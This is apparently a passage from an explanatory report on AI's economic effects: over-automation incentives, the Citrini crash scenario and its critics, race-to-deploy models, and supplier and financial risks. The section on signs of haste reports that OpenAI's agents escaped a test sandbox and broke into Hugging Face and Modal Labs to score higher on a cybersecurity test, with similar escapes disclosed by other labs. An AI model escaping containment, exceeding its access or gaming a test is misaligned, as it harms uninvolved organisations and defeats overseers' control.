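Whatever its rivals do, the firm makes $450,000 more by automating 65%. Promises of restraint don't help, because a firm still gains by breaking its promise even if it expects the others to keep theirs. If six of the seven managed to keep an agreement, they would automate 40%. But outsiders can't easily check how much of a firm's work AI does, so cheating would be hard to detect.

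More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would automate 35% of tasks, two rivals 52.5% each, and a very large number of firms nearly 70%. Workers also lose, because their total income, including what displaced workers recover, falls to about 55% of its original level when firms automate 65% of tasks, compared with about 76% when they automate 35%.

The trap is most extreme when AI is easy to install but saves little. Suppose AI costs 80% as much as a worker and there is no friction. Every firm then automates everything to save 0.20 per task, but the sector loses 0.35 in sales per task, and each firm ends up $1.5 million worse off than if nobody had automated. This resembles the "so-so" automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo warn about. When AI is both cheap and easy to install, the trap can disappear without helping workers. If AI costs 30% as much as a worker and k is 0.35 or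 less, full automation also maximises the firms' joint profit, but workers still lose 70% of their income.

### Which policies change the decision

In this model, a policy reduces over-automation only if it changes what a firm gains or loses from automating one more task, or how much of the lost demand the firm bears. The table applies the paper's formulas to the seven firms.

| Policy | Share firms automate | Share that maximises joint profit |
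|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises income replacement from 30% to 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Tax of 0.30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

Neither a basic income nor a profits tax changes how much a firm automates. A basic income, paid to everyone whether or not they work, adds the same amount to a firm's sales however much it automates. With a profits tax, the choice that maximises profit before tax also maximises what is left after tax. Retraining narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them together, but it does so by making automation less harmful, and firms automate slightly more. If workers own shares, some profit goes to people who spend it in the sector. But even if workers received all the profit, firms would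 still automate about 61%. No firm would start such a scheme voluntarily, because each dollar it gave its workers would bring back only about 7 cents in sales.

The automation tax works because it charges each firm for the part of the loss that falls on its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is 0.30 here. If the government kept the revenue, owners would have good reason to oppose the tax, because the firm with the $10 million wage bill would pay $1.05 million and end up $437,500 worse off than if nobody had automated. If the government returned the revenue to the firms as equal lump sums, each would gain the full $612,500, but displaced workers would get nothing. Using the revenue for retraining or wage insurance would help those workers and could reduce the tax needed later.

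A basic income doesn't slow automation in the model, but it protects households that lose their wages, which may matter more for their economic security. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that the result doesn't cover every design. Payments that go only to displaced workers raise η, so they work like retraining. A basic-income campaigner writing in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* accepts the paper's core idea but rejects its conclusion about basic income.

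### If displaced workers end up better paid

Firms automate too little, rather than too much, if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs. Suppose these workers end up earning 20% more than before, so η is 1.2. Each automated task then adds 0.10 to the sector's sales. A firm receives only a seventh of that benefit, so it automates 71% of its tasks when 80% would be best for the firms as a group. A subsidy of about 0.09 per automated task would correct this.

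Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because displaced workers have usually lost pay. But Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, find large losses when a government sets a fixed AI tax on the assumption that AI replaces workers and AI instead makes them more valuable. They propose a rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidises it when they rise. The government would then not have to guess AI's effect in advance, though wages can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

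### How much depends on the assumptions

The gap depends heavily on η, the share of their pay that displaced workers recover. Jacobson and colleagues found a long-term earnings loss of about 25% in Pennsylvania, which would make η about 0.75 instead of 0.30. Firms would then automate 68% where 57.5% would be best for them together, and they would lose less than 4% of the possible gain by over-automating, compared with nearly three-quarters in the original example. Workers could recover much less if AI displaced many people at once, so the trap is mainly a risk when displacement is fast.

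Real sectors that fit the example are also hard to find. Insurance workers, for instance, don't spend half their income on insurance. If they spend 5% of it that way, insurers over-automate by only 3 percentage points. A sector with λ as high as 0.5 would have to include a large part of the economy, which makes it much harder to assume that the money firms save on wages goes outside the sector.

In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spend half their profits there, firms still automate about 61% of tasks. The model also leaves out what happens to the money firms spend on AI. In the whole economy, that money becomes income for the people who make chips, run power stations and build data centres, and some of it returns to other firms as sales. Demand from outside the sector, including investment and exports, is fixed in the model, so it can't rise to replace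 what workers stop spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the harm, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. That is true, but new spending spreads between industries in the same way.

In the basic model, firms make as much as before and sell it at a lower price, which hurts them but helps customers whose incomes haven't changed. The paper's measure of the loss leaves out this benefit because it counts only profits and workers' money incomes. The omission matters even more when AI produces more per task than a person. Each firm then automates further to take customers from its rivals, but because they all do it, none gains market share. That widens the gap in the model, but customers also get more goods for their money, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that total welfare might not fall.

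Falling wages reduce the incentive to automate, but firms would still automate more than is good for them together. If the wage dropped from 1 to 0.8, they would automate 46% of tasks, while the best rate for them as a group would be 22%. Everyone who still had a job would also earn a fifth less.

Finally, the model has no central bank. If spending fell across the economy, the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates to encourage people and firms to borrow and spend. The economist MacDonell, quoted by Finviz in February 2026, said the United States was far from a liquidity trap, where rates are already so low that cutting them does little. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to lead the Fed, argued that AI would leave room to cut rates without causing inflation, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). Rate cuts could replace much of the lost spending,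 but they wouldn't restore displaced workers' old salaries.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a weakness in how competition works, but they don't claim that a crisis is under way. They suggest looking for mass layoffs alongside falling profits. In late 2026 there are no mass layoffs and no general fall in profits. However, profits in the example rise until firms have automated 35% of tasks and then start to fall, so healthy profits today don't rule out a trap later.

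### When displaced workers can't borrow

Another argument for slowing automation is that workers who lose their jobs may be unable to borrow, which can be a problem even without competition between firms or a fall in demand. A bookkeeper who loses her job may expect to earn a decent wage again in five years. She would like to borrow against that future income to pay the rent now, but few banks lend to the unemployed. A dollar today is therefore worth much more to her than a dollar later. Her employer can borrow easily and compares present and future profits at the market interest rate, so it doesn't account for how much she needs the money now. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that firms then automate too much, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality.

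They fitted their model to US data, including changes in occupations' wages since 1980. Without intervention, half of the eventual automation takes place within 16 years. The best policy extends this to 22 years with a tax that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The gains are modest, with overall welfare rising by 0.20%. Workers in automated occupations benefit as much as if their consumption rose by 0.80%, while other workers lose the equivalent of 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%.

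This argument is better supported than the layoff trap, because there is good evidence that displaced workers struggle to borrow. It also supports helping them directly. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that payments worth about $20,000 to the average worker whose job is automated would do as much for those workers as the tax. They think a government might have to slow automation instead, because the payments would cost far more than the US now budgets for workers displaced by trade. The layoff trap, by contrast, would remain even if everyone could borrow freely, but it would disappear in a sector with only one firm.

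Both arguments support a temporary tax if displaced workers gradually find good jobs. The 0.30 comes from parameters chosen for illustration, so it and the 7% are not competing estimates of the right rate. Measuring and taxing automation in practice is a separate problem.

### The Citrini scenario

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a much more dramatic account of how layoffs could destroy demand. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a memo from June 2028, and Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

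The crisis begins when companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. In one example, a firm cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. The displaced workers buy less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and cut their own staff. Some firms that sell to other businesses lose revenue too. A software company that charges per user loses 15% of its licences when its clients cut 15% of their employees. The damage is large because the people losing their jobs are well paid, and the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending. Loan defaults then make the crisis worse.

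Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake". Most falls in demand slow down on their own. If layoffs remove $100 of spending, and the firms that lose those sales make cuts that remove another $50, then $25 and so on, the total loss levels off near $200. The loss grows without limit only if each round is at least as big as the one before. Citrini expects this because it assumes AI will keep getting better and cheaper, so every struggling company finds more jobs to cut. In the scenario, lower interest rates don't help because they can't make a $180,000 product manager competitive with software that costs $200 a month.

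*The AI Layoff Trap* appeared eight days later and cites the scenario. It supports one important step by explaining why companies that saw the danger would keep cutting jobs, but its model doesn't produce a spiral. Firms choose once how much to automate and stop at 65% of tasks, because the rest cost too much to hand over, and sales fall by a fixed amount. The model has no banks, house prices or dates, so it doesn't support the scenario's 10.2% unemployment figure or its 2028 date. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume, rather than show, that nobody else's spending rises to replace what displaced workers stop spending, and Citrini's critics dispute that assumption.

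### The market reaction and the rebuttals

On Monday 23 February, the day after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". But President Trump had just announced higher tariffs (Newser's *Dow Drops 822 Points After Trump Ramps Up New Tariffs*, 2026). Technology shares had also been falling since late January (SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues*, 2026), when Anthropic released new tools for office work.

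The largest falls are hard to attribute to the scenario. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that IBM lost 13%, its worst day since 2000. Citrini's scenario doesn't mention IBM, and Anthropic had just shown that its models could work with COBOL, an old programming language important to IBM's business. American Express, KKR and Blackstone, which the scenario does name, also fell. Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, doubts that professional analysts learned anything new from the scenario and thinks traders panicked together. Either way, one day's fall in share prices is very little evidence of whether the scenario's economics is right.

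Smith mainly objects that Citrini never sets out a model of the economy, so readers can't tell which assumptions cause the crash. He sees two ways an AI boom could cause a crash, including a financial crisis set off by failing businesses, but considers both unlikely. He also thinks governments would know how to respond.

Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), from a large trading firm, disputes the scenario in more detail. It argues that companies adopt new technology slowly, and that a rush to automate would push up the price of computing power until people became cheaper again for some tasks. It also notes that job adverts for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. As evidence of slow adoption, it cites daily use of AI at work, which looked stable. That evidence is now weaker because hours of AI use at work have been rising, though they are still far below what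 the scenario requires.

Citadel's central objection is to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households. In those accounts, everything produced has a buyer. If output rises while workers buy less, investment, government spending, exports or purchases by owners must have risen. *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, similarly argues that AI companies could not earn all that revenue if nobody could afford to buy anything. It adds that falling prices would make people's savings worth more.

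This is a good reply to the idea that output could soar with no one to buy it, but it is less effective against the rest of the scenario, in which the economy is shrinking by the second quarter of 2027. The accounts balance in a recession too, because firms that can't find buyers produce less. Falling prices also don't reduce a family's fixed mortgage payment. Citadel's case against a slump therefore depends on its further claim that most profits would be spent, invested or taxed, and that governments would step in if they weren't. Citadel concludes that a lasting collapse in demand would require much faster adoption, near-total replacement of workers, hardly any new investment, no government response and unlimited computing power. Those conditions are probably too strict for an ordinary recession, which needs only a temporary fall in spending, but they are reasonable for a spiral that never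 stops.

The critics are therefore more convincing on the endless spiral than on the harm to workers. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when Britain's output per person grew but wages stagnated. Demand didn't collapse, but most workers gained little. Citrini's product manager, whose pay falls from $180,000 a year to $45,000 when she becomes an Uber driver, would be no better off even if shareholders spent all of the $135,000 she lost.

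## Why do companies deploy AI before they understand it, and what does that cost?

Competition can push companies to release or adopt AI before they know how it will behave. Suppose two developers are racing to build the same kind of product, and the first to finish wins a market worth 100. If they work at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. A developer that cuts its testing short while its rival is careful raises its chance to 80%. But each developer that rushes adds a 10% chance of an accident that costs both of them 100, perhaps because customers stop trusting the technology.

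| One developer's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | 10 |
| It rushes | 70 | 30 |

Rushing pays 20 more whatever the rival does. It adds 30 to what a developer can expect from the prize and costs it only 10 in accident risk, because the other 10 falls on the rival. So both rush, and each ends up with 30 instead of 50. Together they gain nothing from the haste, since the market is worth 100 whoever wins it. (Customers may benefit from getting a product sooner, which the example leaves out.)

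Developers may keep racing at an expected loss even when the danger grows. Suppose each developer that rushes adds a 28% chance of an accident instead of 10%. If both rush, each can expect to lose 6. A developer that slows down while its rival keeps rushing can expect to lose 8, and one that leaves the market can expect to lose 28. Slowing down becomes the better choice for each only when the chance of an accident added by each rushing developer exceeds 30%.

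### More competitors and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if a rival's does. Enmity, e, is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

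If no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included, n teams all choose

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The formula comes from weighing up a small cut in safety, say 0.01. The cut raises a team's chance of finishing first by 0.01/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. It also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost.

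The risk of disaster depends on the number of teams and what they know. These figures set both μ and e to 1, for illustration only.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% |
| Its own skill | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% |

Less hostility makes the race much safer. When e is 0.5 and nobody's skill is known, two teams choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60%. Adding teams can also lower the risk if skill matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, with e at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

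The danger grows when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut back on safety to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak can compensate only by taking risks.

### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

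They find a critical number of firms below which each firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above that number, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This is also why the two developers in the example kept racing at a 28% accident risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which the loser of the race expects ruin anyway. The size of the catastrophe then has no effect on the decision to deploy.

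Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI closer. It also raises the risk of disaster if there are more firms than the critical number, but can lower that risk if there are fewer. This is probably because firms that expect to gain from AGI spend some of the extra resources on protecting that gain. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with two or three developers.

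The model might explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on the race. If a rule bound everyone, none of them would have to sacrifice safety to keep up. Their calls are therefore weak evidence of either public spirit or hypocrisy.

### Could developers slow down by themselves?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between labs racing and labs following a common rule. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI models more capable, and a catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of every lab.

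| Situation | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, if arriving early didn't help them win | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule that binds all labs | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Gan then worked out how much being first must matter to labs for them to race that fast. Comparing the rows is more useful than looking at any one of them. The risk would be 33% if labs still competed for the market but counted all the danger that their own speed creates, and 12% if the reward for speed were removed instead. On these numbers, labs' wish to beat rivals adds more risk than their indifference to rivals' losses.

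Slowing down helps only if safety researchers learn something useful in the extra time. Otherwise, delay would just prolong the period of danger, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not slow the labs.

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule does. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda expect rivals to slow down too if one firm convincingly commits to caution. Gan finds that their response depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab keeps even if it loses. He considers labs that start at the same pace, one of which then slows down slightly. If that lab has only one rival, the rival slows down too. With four labs, the others slow down only if the prize is more than eight times what each lab keeps even if it loses, and they speed up if it is smaller.

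Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two firms that care only about profit can sometimes hold back without government intervention. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and there is no danger unless the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. For example, profits might grow by 10% a year when both firms go at full speed and by 5% when both keep to the pace of safety research. Going at full speed carries the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is constant, both firms do better by holding back once it exceeds 5% a year.

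Two competing companies won't always hold back from racing to deploy AI, because each could still gain by pulling ahead. Both race when the risk is low, but racing can't last when the risk is high enough. At levels in between, each company does what it expects the other to do, so either outcome is possible. Public promises to hold back could then affect the outcome by changing those expectations.

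Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and never respond to each other. Real developers release new models every few months and watch their rivals closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion probably fits them better. Gan finds that if every lab published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, since no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late, keep some work private and worry about foreign competitors.

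### Signs of haste among developers

In the best-documented case of haste, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

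Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't doing enough about security, months before its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and other organizations. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that the employees thought the company was monitoring its newest models poorly during tests and said it added no further safeguards in response.

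OpenAI replied that it takes every safety report seriously and has slowed some of its AI research (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems, so the problem extends beyond one badly run company.

Competition may not explain all of this. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some OpenAI staff had raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT. The commercial race had barely begun then, so poor management or fast growth could be partly to blame.

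Short intervals between releases also leave less time for tests. The two models that led Epoch's October trial each had a successor by November. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. A quick test can still be good, because developers can automate much of the work and a small update may need less checking. But people also need time to notice behaviour that no test was designed to detect.

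Some AI companies' safety policies explicitly allow changes in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception. The argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint does little to reduce a danger that a careless rival has already created. Critics can object that if every developer has such a clause, the least careful company can lower the standard for all.

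More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international framework to slow AI development. The petition stated that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". This is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, but it doesn't show how much testing the companies would have done without it.

### What encourages caution

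Liability can make caution more profitable than rushing. In the two-developer example, suppose an accident also costs customers and bystanders 200. If the developer that caused it has to compensate them and the other developer, it loses 400 in total, including its own 100. A 10% chance of losing 400 is an expected cost of 40, more than the 30 it gains by rushing, so it will be careful. But if it would go bankrupt after paying 150 in compensation, it can lose only 250. Its expected cost falls to 25, and rushing is again more profitable.

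Courts also need to be able to trace the harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The harm was easy to trace because one customer had lost a known sum through one wrong answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It also warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful competitor.

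Customers reward some kinds of caution even without pressure from the courts. A bank won't keep paying for software that gives wrong account balances, so developers compete to make their products reliable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* therefore predicts that strong competition will lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. It finds that they have much less incentive to study rare catastrophes, since customers comparing two products can't tell which is less likely to cause one.

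A careful company might also do better in the long run. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that a latecomer can overtake the winner of a race if it handles accidents better. Suppose the leader earns 100 a year from AI and loses 90 to accidents, while a rival that starts two years later has 5% lower accident costs. The leader nets 10 a year and the rival 14.5, so the rival catches up about four and a half years after it starts. If accidents cost the leader only 10 a year, the leader nets 90 and the rival 90.5, so catching up takes 360 years. The argument gives companies a strong reason for caution when accidents are very costly, but Jackson describes the costs so far as relatively modest.

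Developers sometimes hold models back. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. OpenAI paused some training after the July breach and later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as 凤凰网 reports. These decisions suggest that competition doesn't force developers to release every model. They may not have caused much delay, though, since GPT-6.2 Astra was available less than two months after reports that OpenAI would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

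Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The same article reports that six large AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects the audits to reduce some risks without slowing the race.

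Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded company builds the most powerful AI first and others adopt its standards. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026) argues that people should hold Anthropic to this ideal, and notes that earlier technology firms' mottos have aged badly. The race models suggest that rivals may follow a leader that visibly commits to caution, but also that another company at the front gives them one more competitor to beat. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence yet on how well these work over time.

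### Why the companies that buy AI hurry too

A company that uses AI but doesn't develop it can still be under pressure to act before it knows whether the software works. Suppose replacing its support staff would save $3 million a year if the software works, but there is an even chance that it will fail. Failure would cost $1 million in lost business in the first year and another $4 million to rehire staff. Replacing everyone at once would therefore lose the company an average of $1 million in the first year. A trial on a tenth of the calls would lose about $100,000 on average and help the company decide whether to go further.

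The trial looks worse once a rival has switched. If the software works, the rival can cut its prices and take, say, $3 million of business from a company that is still testing. There is a 50% chance of this, so the trial's expected result falls to −$1.6 million and immediate replacement becomes the better bet. But a company that waited may instead win customers from a rival whose software disappoints them.

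Managers can have an incentive to deploy AI quickly even without a rival. The savings on wages appear in the next quarterly report, but dissatisfied customers may not leave until their contracts end a year later. Investors who see only the savings may reward the decision before anyone knows whether it was a good one.

Some executives have ordered their staff to use AI. In April 2025 the head of Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for online shops, told teams they had to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking for more people. Such an order can be sensible, because employees may not try a useful tool unless someone makes them. But if teams have to prove that AI can't do a job, the company may leave the job unfilled when nobody knows whether AI can do it.

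Many companies are adopting AI faster than they are setting up supervision for it. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter used AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing agents that act on their own.

A few companies have publicly reversed course. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting human agents again, though it kept the assistant. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice system. It withdrew the cuts in August and apologised, after the staff union said call volumes were rising and managers had to answer phones.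 Starbucks has also returned to hiring baristas.

These cases show that some companies replaced staff, or planned to, before they knew the result. They don't show how often this happens, because a company whose software works well has nothing to reverse, and one that rehires a few people has no reason to announce it. The reversals can also hurt former workers more than the companies. Klarna could advertise for new agents, but a household that had moved or used up its savings in the meantime could not recover as easily.

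### What AI failures have cost so far

Jackson lists incidents in which AI agents deleted companies' code, leaked sensitive information and disrupted online services, and one in which an employee caused a security breach by following an AI tool's instructions. Other systems have made false accusations against people or given harmful advice. Until July 2026, the damage fell mostly on the people and organisations that caused it. The OpenAI breach disclosed that month was different because it affected Hugging Face and Modal Labs, which had no part in the test that led to the attack.

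There is no reliable total for these losses. The public learns about an incident only when a company discloses it or a journalist finds out, so striking failures are more likely to be recorded than dull ones. If an AI assistant makes a small error in every tenth invoice, the loss is hidden in the hours staff spend on corrections. Incident lists also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they don't show how often people used AI without trouble. Earlier work by Jackson and a colleague describes plausible incidents that cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. They based those scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, so the figures are for possible losses, not recorded ones.

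Jackson expects accidents to continue even if companies take precautions, based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some failures are inevitable in systems whose components interact in complicated ways and have little slack between them. If a purchasing agent mistakenly orders thousands of parts instead of one, a clerk who approves each order can easily stop it. But if another company's agent accepts the order automatically and a third agent books the lorries, the mistake can spread before anyone sees it. Limiting how many orders an agent can place per hour restores some slack, but it also reduces the speed that the company bought the software for.

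Connected companies can also underinvest in protection. Suppose an incident at either of two companies spreads to the other and costs each $20 million, and each has a 10% chance a year of starting one. With no protection, each can expect to lose about $4 million. Protection that prevents a company from starting an incident costs $2.5 million. A company that buys it alone saves itself only $2 million, so neither buys it, although each would be $1.5 million better off if both did. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers noticed the same problem among operators of connected infrastructure and suggested that businesses solve it together.

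### When many companies depend on one supplier

If ten companies each have a 5% chance a year of a failure that costs $10 million, their combined expected loss is $5 million a year, whether they use ten suppliers or one. With ten unconnected suppliers, four or more of the companies will fail in the same year only about once in a thousand years. With a single supplier whose failure stops all ten, they will lose $100 million together once every twenty years on average. Customers who would normally switch to a competitor can't, because the competitor is down too.

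Jackson's example of a shared failure is the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, which did not involve AI. A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, which insures against computer outages, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at about $5.4 billion.

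Technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. A faulty AI model could do less damage if its developer runs it in its own data centres, because the developer can restore the previous version for everyone at once. But it could also do more damage, because its errors may be harder to spot than a crashed computer. If a new version of a model starts to misjudge a certain kind of insurance claim, every insurer that uses it could make the same mistake for months before anyone notices.

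Open-weight models reduce dependence on a single developer because a company can keep a copy that nobody else can change or switch off. But many companies download these models from Hugging Face, one of the two companies that OpenAI's agents broke into. An attacker who altered a popular model there could affect every company that later downloaded it.

### Lost skills and insurance

Companies can limit the damage from a failure if their staff can still do the work without AI. Jackson recommends keeping such fallbacks for essential services, but they cost money every year and may go unused for a long time. A company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to drop them. If it has also stopped hiring beginners, it may have nobody left who can do the work.

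People can also lose skills while keeping their jobs. A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology examined doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the fall. The result is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and the change took only months.

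Insurance would normally spread the cost of rare failures, but insurers can't easily price a risk with so little history. Shared suppliers make this harder. In the example with ten companies, an insurer with $30 million in reserve could pay every claim in 99.9% of years if the failures were unconnected. If all ten shared a supplier, the insurer would run out of money once every twenty years on average, even though expected claims are the same.

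By late 2025, several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some business policies. Jackson compares the uncertainty with the period after the 2001 attacks, when many people feared that private insurers would stop covering terrorism. An exclusion gives a company more reason to be careful, because it must pay for its own accidents. It also means a small firm could go bankrupt after one serious failure, leaving its employees without jobs and the people it harmed without full compensation.

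## Could AI cause a financial crisis?

AI could cost lenders a great deal whether it succeeds or disappoints. If it succeeds, well-paid workers may lose the incomes that pay their mortgages, and companies whose products AI replaces may default on their debts. If it disappoints, the losses fall on whoever paid for the data centres and chips, often with borrowed money.

Losses turn into a crisis only when lenders can't absorb them. Suppose a bank has made loans of 100, using 92 from depositors and other creditors and 8 of capital from its shareholders. If the bank loses 2 on bad loans, its shareholders are poorer but everyone else is safe. If it loses 7, depositors may fear for their money and withdraw it, and the bank will probably stop making new loans. When many lenders are in this position at once, even sound businesses can't borrow, and some of them fail.

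### When well-paid borrowers lose their income

A bank usually loses money on a mortgage only if the borrower can't keep up the payments and the home sells for less than the debt. Suppose a couple owe €200,000 on a flat worth €250,000, and one of them loses a job as an insurance analyst. If they can't keep up the payments, they can sell the flat, repay the bank and keep about €37,500 after selling costs of 5%. But if many analysts in the same city have to sell and prices fall by 25%, the sale raises only about €178,000. The couple lose their home and their savings in it, and the bank may lose about €22,000.

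Consumer loans are riskier for the lender because there is often nothing to sell if the borrower defaults. A household short of money may also stop paying its credit card first to keep its home.

So far, AI seems to have affected few people with mortgages. The best evidence of harm is in the hiring of workers in their early twenties, while employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the same AI-exposed occupations has grown. If that pattern continued, banks would have fewer first-time buyers long before they had many defaults. The danger to banks would begin if experienced workers lost their jobs or took large pay cuts.

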